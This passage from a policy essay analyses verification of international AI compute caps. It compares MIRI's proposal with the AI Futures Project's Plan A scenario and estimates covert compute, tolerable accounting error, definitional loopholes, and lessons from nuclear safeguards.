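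This comparison is reassuring only if the violator trains its model from scratch. It could instead continue training a model from before the agreement. MIRI's proposal would permit post-training of older models up to 10^23 FLOP, and the hidden cluster would reach that limit in seven hours. In 90 days, the cluster could use 310 times the limit, or about eight times all the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1. Nobody has measured how much capability an older model would gain from so much post-training. But the violator would start with the older model's capabilities, and any improvement on the best available model would put it ahead of every compliant developer.

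Someone could also break the rules with much smaller clusters. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the 16 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored would need five years to reach the cap, but only 18 days to reach the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring should begin. MIRI admits that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of that size reliably. Twenty such clusters, each within the limit and together worth about $10 million, could reach the cap in 90 days if the owner linked them with little loss of efficiency. A higher cap would be easier to enforce, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. MIRI considered this but gave it little weight.

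### Plan A and its hidden half million

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes an agreement called Plan A. The group recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it. In the scenario, the United States and China make the deal in 2029, a year before AI systems would otherwise have taken over AI research completely, and it delays superintelligence until 2040.

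Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how monitored development continues in the meantime. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that each side's inspectors can audit. They agree on a ceiling for AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people, and spend the following years using those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. All AI research is public throughout.

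According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% unaccounted for. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and both sides were competent. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. The story branch with a covert project assumes about 500,000, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

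How much compute 1.5% represents depends on whether it is a share of the world's supply or of China's. The supplement's range refers to the world's compute, whereas Astral Codex Ten also applies its figure to China's chips alone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's current supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million, and cites a world total of 20 million. On these estimates, 1.5% of China's current supply would be 42,000 H100-equivalents and 1.5% of the world's would be 300,000.

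All these estimates are guesses about how well two governments would hide compute and search for it. Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's writers, says in the follow-up *Plan A* that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

### Why the hidden project is expected to lag

The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to make slow progress because it has so little compute for research. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario are used for AI research and development, which is 200 times as many as the covert project has. Astral Codex Ten reports that it would therefore take the covert project more than a decade to set off a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research.

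A slowdown of this size doesn't require extreme assumptions, though some readers of the scenario found it hard to believe because the deal begins only about a year before the open race would have produced superintelligence. Suppose research speed grows only with the square root of compute. A project with a 200th of the compute then works at about a fourteenth of the speed (√200 ≈ 14), so it needs about 14 years to do a year of open research. The table applies this rule to other hidden stocks and shows what each could train in 90 days at 40% of the 16-bit peak.

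| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) | Multiple of MIRI's cap | Years to match one year of open research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 31 | 100 |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 6.2 × 10^26 | 620 | 22 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1,600 | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 4.7 × 10^27 | 4,700 | 8 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 8.7 × 10^27 | 8,700 | 6 |

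The last column is a rough calculation, not the scenario's own model. It leaves out any speedup from automated research and treats all the permitted research compute as one programme. In an open race, rival companies would divide that compute and duplicate each other's work, so the covert project would trail any one of them by less. Even so, the column shows that the covert project's timeline depends heavily on the size of the hidden stock. At the top of the supplement's range, the covert project needs six years, and Plan A takes about eleven.

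Under joint control of chip production, the covert project can't easily replace chips that fail or buy faster ones, while the permitted stock keeps growing. If the permitted stock doubled every year, a hidden share of 0.25% would shrink to less than 0.01% in five years.

### Leaked algorithms

Critics reply that the covert project doesn't have to do the research itself. Under Plan A everyone publishes their algorithms, so a secret team could read the results of work done on 100 million chips and use its own compute for training. If it obtained every improvement immediately, it would trail only because its training runs were smaller. With 200 times less compute, it would be about 21 ECI points behind (4.0 × ln 200), or a year and a half at the recent pace of progress. It could also use methods that the agreement forbids, since only the risk of discovery would stop it.

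The AI Futures Project proposes getting most of the permitted progress from larger training runs and as little as possible from better algorithms, because algorithms spread to covert projects and chips in monitored data centres don't. But some kinds of algorithmic progress are hard to pass on in a paper, such as large collections of reinforcement-learning tasks, software designed for particular hardware, and methods that work only at very large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains depended on scale, which supports the last example, although their finding rests on a long extrapolation from small models.

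How well this answer holds up depends on how much the covert project improves during the scenario's pause. In the mid-2030s, the permitted developers stop at the agreed ceiling for about five years while the covert project continues. To reach that ceiling with 200 times less compute, the covert project needs a training recipe 200 times as efficient. That would take nearly five years if recipes became three times as efficient each year, and a little over two years if they became ten times as efficient each year. The covert project could therefore catch up during the pause if public algorithmic progress continues at anything like today's pace, but not if it slows as much as the AI Futures Project hopes.

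Other critics fear that a new kind of learning algorithm might produce dangerous systems on modest hardware, or make existing open-weight models dangerous. Under Plan A, its inventors would have to publish it. Astral Codex Ten accepts a version of this concern. Once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide the machines, and two states that distrust each other could no longer verify a deal. MIRI's proposal has the same weakness, but it tries to delay that point more directly by banning algorithmic research.

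### Ratios and absolute danger

The same 500,000 hidden chips could train a model with 1,600 times the compute that MIRI's proposal allows, but they make up only 0.5% of the research compute in Plan A. A small hidden capacity gives a violator a large compute advantage under a low cap because compliant developers are barred from using most of their own chips for training. If the cap is high, the violator has to outdo rivals who are using their chips.

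Part of this contrast comes from the dates. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect within a year or two, when there would be far fewer chips to hide than in the scenario's 2029. A state that hid 0.25% of today's world total would have 50,000 H100-equivalents. In 90 days, those chips could perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 160 times the cap but less than half the compute used to train Grok 3.

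A smaller ratio also doesn't make the hidden project less dangerous in absolute terms. Under Plan A, a covert team could draw on years of published research and might start from systems close to the best human experts. Under MIRI's proposal, it would start from models that already existed when the agreement took effect. A secret programme would also stand out more under MIRI's proposal, because any factories, robots or weapons it used a better model to build would appear in an economy that had few of them, whereas Plan A's economy would be full of them.

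Plan A's large permitted stock of compute is also a risk if the agreement collapses. Larsen reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because its owners could quickly redirect it to a race for superintelligence. Holding back compute instead of algorithms might reduce this risk, and Larsen thinks it would also be easier to enforce. But with fewer permitted chips, a covert project of a given size would be faster relative to the open programme. If only 5 million H100-equivalents were used for research instead of 100 million, a covert project with 500,000 would have a tenth of the open programme's compute. By the square-root rule, it would work at about a third of the open programme's speed instead of a fourteenth.

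## How much accounting error a cap can tolerate

No inspector can count training compute exactly, so the parties to a treaty have to decide how much error they can live with. Running the conversion from compute to capability backwards gives a first answer. With a fixed training recipe, r times the compute raises capability by k × ln(r), so a gap of d index units corresponds to a compute ratio of e^(d/k). If the parties can accept a gap of d, the largest excess they can tolerate, as a share of the cap, is

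tolerable error = e^(d/k) − 1

Nobody has published a treaty tolerance calculated this way. All the tolerances below are derived from Ho and colleagues' slopes and rates of progress.

### From an acceptable lead to an acceptable error

Suppose the parties would accept a violator being one month ahead. The best models gained 0.55 index units a year, or 0.046 a month. At the average slope of 0.168, a month's gain takes e^(0.046/0.168) = 1.31 times as much compute, so a run could exceed the cap by 31%.

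| Acceptable lead | Tolerable error | Range for k from 0.20 to 0.12 | If the lead compounds | If rivals improve only through better recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 6% | 5–9% | 3% | 3% |
| One month | 31% | 26–47% | 15% | 16% |
| Three months | 127% | 99–215% | 51% | 56% |
| Six months | 414% | 296–889% | 127% | 144% |

The fourth column assumes the violator also has more compute for research and that its lead in effective compute grows to the square of the compute ratio. The last column uses the pace from better recipes alone, 0.3 units a year, which is probably closer to conditions under a cap that holds. If both assumptions apply, a one-month lead allows an error of only 8%.

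If the acceptable lead is defined in months, the tolerance for accounting error rises when AI progress speeds up, because a month then covers a larger capability gap. At the faster pace that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024, a one-month lead allows an error of 41%. Parties who don't want to relax their accounting just as progress accelerates could define the lead in index points instead. One ECI point allows an error of about 28%.

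### Official margins of error

European regulators already use a margin close to the one-month figure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should estimate training compute for the AI Act, which sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission accepts any method if developers judge that the true amount lies within 30% of the figure they report. It allows this margin because developers may have to estimate compute before a run has finished, and it expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

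A developer that used 1.3 times its reported compute would gain about 29 days of frontier progress. The gap can be larger between two developers that report the same figure. If one used 30% more than it reported and the other 30% less, the first used 1.3 / 0.7 = 1.86 times as much compute as the second, which equals 2.3 months of progress.

The Commission doesn't give a confidence level for its margin, so it's unclear how often an honest estimate may fall outside it. A margin defined this loosely may be good enough for a threshold that triggers testing and reporting. Under a prohibition, though, a developer could aim for the top of the range every time. A treaty could prevent this by requiring the upper end of the error range to stay within the cap. A developer with a 30% margin could then report at most 77% of the cap (1 / 1.3).

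Whether developers can achieve 30% depends on their records. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared two estimates for each of 23 models, one based on the hardware used and the other on the model's size and training data. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Some pairs therefore probably differed by more than a factor of two, although an earlier comparison cited in the study found a maximum of two. Detailed information makes estimates much more accurate. For Llama 3.1-405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% below a calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts.

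Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates and combine them with the geometric mean. When two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within 18% of each. Averaging reduces honest error, but it can obscure evidence of cheating. If a developer's stated model size and token count give 10^24 FLOP while its chip logs give 2 × 10^24, the mean is 1.4 × 10^24. Treaty inspectors would do better to investigate the discrepancy and use the higher figure in the meantime.

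Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave techniques out of their detailed reports if these together use less than 20% of training compute, unless regulators ask for them. A run with the full 20% left out used 1.25 times the reported compute. Adding a 30% estimation error raises the ratio to 1.6, worth about 1.8 months. Their defence of this tolerance is that compute thresholds are set in factors of ten, which doesn't help a treaty whose parties care about a one-month lead.

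Some small uses of compute also have a large effect. In one stage of post-training, the research institute AllenAI taught its Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP by the study's estimate, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

### What counts as training compute

Disagreements over definitions can change the total far more than measurement error does. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* points out that Executive Order 14110 never specified whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold, whereas the AI Act counts it. Even the Commission's guidelines and the study written to inform them disagree on several points:

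| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating training text with another model | Counts, including discarded text, unless the text is public | Would not count if other developers could reuse the text |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Does not count | Does not count if the teacher stays fixed, but running it does |
| Experiments that don't contribute to the final model's parameters | Do not count | Do not count |
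| Training several models that become parts of a new one | All of it counts | Only the largest model's compute counts |

Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^24 FLOP each and builds a larger model from them. Under the Commission's rule, the larger model counts as using at least 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's cap. Under the rule Erben and colleagues recommend, the ten starting models together add only 10^24 FLOP to the count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way, but found no evidence that anyone does. The combined model would probably gain less capability than a single run with ten times the compute, since the ten models may have learned much the same things.

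The Commission's exemption for public text also has a loophole. A developer could use DeepSeek-R1 to generate a trillion tokens with about 7% of the compute allowed by MIRI's cap, then keep that compute out of its total by publishing the text.

Low-precision arithmetic is also disputed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. Erben and colleagues also want to count the operations that chips actually perform, but they suggest that the 6 in the usual formula could fall to 0.16 for models with one-bit parameters. They get 0.16 by dividing 6 by a 38-fold energy saving, which isn't the same as a 38-fold reduction in operations. If a treaty adopted 0.16, a developer could train such a model on 38 times as many tokens without exceeding the cap.

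A loose definition favours nobody if all developers use it the same way. It becomes a problem when one side interprets it differently or moves its work into whatever the definition leaves out.

### Errors that lean one way

The tolerance formula applies to the total error in one run. When inspectors add up many measurements, random errors partly cancel. If 100 equally large sites each have a random error of 5%, the error in their combined total is about 0.5%. But if inspectors use the same wrong conversion from electricity to FLOP at every site, and it makes each figure 5% too low, the total is also 5% too low.

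Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how a violator could exploit errors in estimating compute from a data centre's power consumption. Inspectors would have to assume how efficiently the developer uses its chips, and a developer that beat the assumed efficiency would have compute left over for secret work. Assuming a very high efficiency would close this gap, but inspectors would then overestimate the compute used by less efficient honest developers, who might be unable to account for the difference. Training runs typically reach 20 to 60% of peak speed, according to Erben and colleagues. If inspectors assumed 60%, a developer at 20% would appear to have used three times its real compute. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best efficiency that developers can achieve in practice and helping honest ones to reach it.

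### Small errors pooled into one run

A violator could also take a little unrecorded compute from many places and put it all into one model. Suppose that a state has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the central estimate for China's current supply, and that inspectors can't account for 1% of their working time. Over 90 days, at 40% of peak speed in the 16-bit format, the missing time amounts to

28,000 × 90 × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP

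That is 87 times MIRI's cap. To keep the pooled error within 31% of the cap, inspectors could overlook the work of only 100 chips.

| Cap (FLOP) | Excess worth one month (31% of the cap) | H100 chips that produce it in 90 days | Share of 2.8 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 100 | 0.004% |
| 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1,000 | 0.04% |
| 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 4% |

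A cap of 10^24 FLOP can tolerate a 31% error in the record of a single run but almost no error in a national account of chip time.

The calculation assumes that a violator can train across many sites without losing much efficiency. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately make the same pessimistic assumption and conclude that inspectors must cover small data centres as well as large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that violators could combine clusters that inspectors had exempted as too small.

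Adding up the discrepancies across sites helps inspectors detect such a scheme. If a violator takes 2% of the compute at each of the 100 sites, each loss is well within the normal error of 5%. But the total is also off by 2%, and chance would explain only about 0.5%. This check fails if the violator can blame a measurement bias shared by the sites. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to discourage states from building a significant violation from many doubtful ones.

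### Facilities that inspectors don't know about

Chips at a secret site cause no discrepancy in anyone's records, so better measurement at known sites won't reveal them. Estimates of untraced chips, such as the AI Futures Project's 1.5%, therefore can't be entered into the tolerance formula as an error margin. Baker and colleagues borrow a distinction from nuclear inspections, where a state's declaration has to be correct and complete. Measurement shows whether the declaration is correct, but inspectors have to search for undeclared sites to find out whether it is complete.

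### Setting the cap below the feared level

The formula also assumes that every small capability gap is harmless. If a dangerous ability appears at 1.05 times the cap, a 31% tolerance is far too large. In the earlier example of a threshold between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP, a 31% excess has about a 3% chance of crossing it.

The parties can protect themselves against accounting error by setting the cap lower. If they fear what a run of F FLOP could produce and expect to miss overruns of up to a fraction e of the cap, they should set the cap at F / (1 + e). Every compliant developer then gives up some capability, and the margin gradually shrinks as training recipes improve.

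| Largest excess that might go unnoticed | Cap, as a share of the feared level | Capability that compliant developers give up | Time until a run at the cap reaches the feared capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 1 month | 3 months |
| 100% | 50% | 2.5 months | 8 months |
| 900% | 10% | 8 months | 25 months |

The third column measures the loss in months of frontier progress at 0.55 units a year. The last column assumes that recipes become three times as efficient each year. If they become ten times as efficient a year, the margins last about half as long. The parties would then have to lower the cap regularly or restrict algorithmic research, as MIRI proposes. They also have to choose the feared level without knowing where it is, and that guess could easily be wrong by more than any of these margins.

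*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a threshold below the frontier the most cautious choice, though one that may burden developers unnecessarily. It placed the frontier at 10^25 FLOP in March 2025, when Epoch AI's estimates already put Grok 3 above 10^26. Official thresholds can be slow to catch up as frontier compute grows. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the European Commission had not committed to updating the EU threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to.

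### Lessons from nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked with imperfect accounts for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the agency's system as centred on measuring and tracking that material, supported by seals, cameras and inspections. Three terms in the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) have rough equivalents for compute.

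A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear weapon. The closest equivalent for compute is the excess that would give an unacceptable lead. At MIRI's cap, an excess of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP would give a one-month lead.

Timely detection means discovering the diversion of a significant quantity before the state could turn it into a weapon. A hundred chips would take 90 days to perform 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but 10,000 chips would take 22 hours. How often inspectors need to check therefore depends on how many chips could be misused at once.

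Material unaccounted for is the difference between the amount of material a plant should have according to its books and the amount found in a physical count. Measurement error can produce a difference even when no material has been diverted, so inspectors check whether the difference is too large for error to explain. They could apply the same test to compute by comparing the work a developer declared with the work the chips could have done, estimated from power sensors, for example.

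The nuclear system also shows why stating an error as a percentage can mislead. Suppose that a weapon takes 10 units of material and that inspectors can measure a plant's output to within 1%. The error is 1 unit a year at a plant that handles 100 units a year, but 100 units at a plant that handles 10,000, which is enough for ten weapons. Similarly, if a state has millions of chips and the cap is low, a small percentage error in accounting for them could hide enough compute to exceed the cap.

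### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the amount changes slowly as weapon designs improve. The equivalent amount of compute is unknown and falls as training recipes improve, so a "significant quantity" of compute would have to be revised often, and each revision could start a new dispute.

Nuclear material also still exists after somebody diverts it. When the IAEA's findings are ambiguous, it can have a plant's entire stock measured again, which Baker and colleagues describe as a common but costly response. Inspectors can recount chips too, but they can't recount the computation those chips performed last month, so they have to rely on logs or sensor readings made at the time. Recovering stolen plutonium removes the threat, but deleting an illegal model might not, because its owner may have kept a copy.

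Chips spend most of their time on legitimate work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI data centres between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Still, compute is easier to account for than the other inputs to AI. Baker and colleagues note that datasets and algorithms take up almost no physical space, whereas large-scale AI needs specialised chips and a lot of power.

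### Detecting a violation in time to respond

During the Cold War, American officials developed a standard for judging arms-control treaties: whether they could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator its benefit. They did not have to catch every violation. Applied to a compute cap, this standard would allow small accounting errors if the resulting lead were shorter than the time a violator needed to exploit it.

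How much risk to accept is a political decision. Daley gives the example of the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. The acceptable lead in the tolerance formula is also a political choice, and opponents of an agreement could keep demanding a smaller one.

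Greater accuracy may also require access that states are reluctant to give. Chip logs could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. Daley expects states to restrict such data out of fear of espionage, which would leave more uncertainty and lead their rivals to demand more access. Insisting on accounting that is accurate to within 5%, when 30% would be enough, could therefore prevent an agreement.

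Timing may matter more than the last few percentage points of accuracy. Daley warns that if inspectors discover a prohibited run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. 10,000 chips could complete a run at MIRI's cap in three days, so a daily check accurate to within 30% would be more useful than a yearly audit accurate to within 1%.

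The parties should also avoid treating the tolerance as extra allowance, or a cap with a 31% tolerance becomes a cap 31% higher. They could instead use it to decide how strongly to respond. Baker and colleagues describe responses that escalate from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive access and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the suspect's chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter. If inspectors can't get sufficient assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors verify that they stay off.
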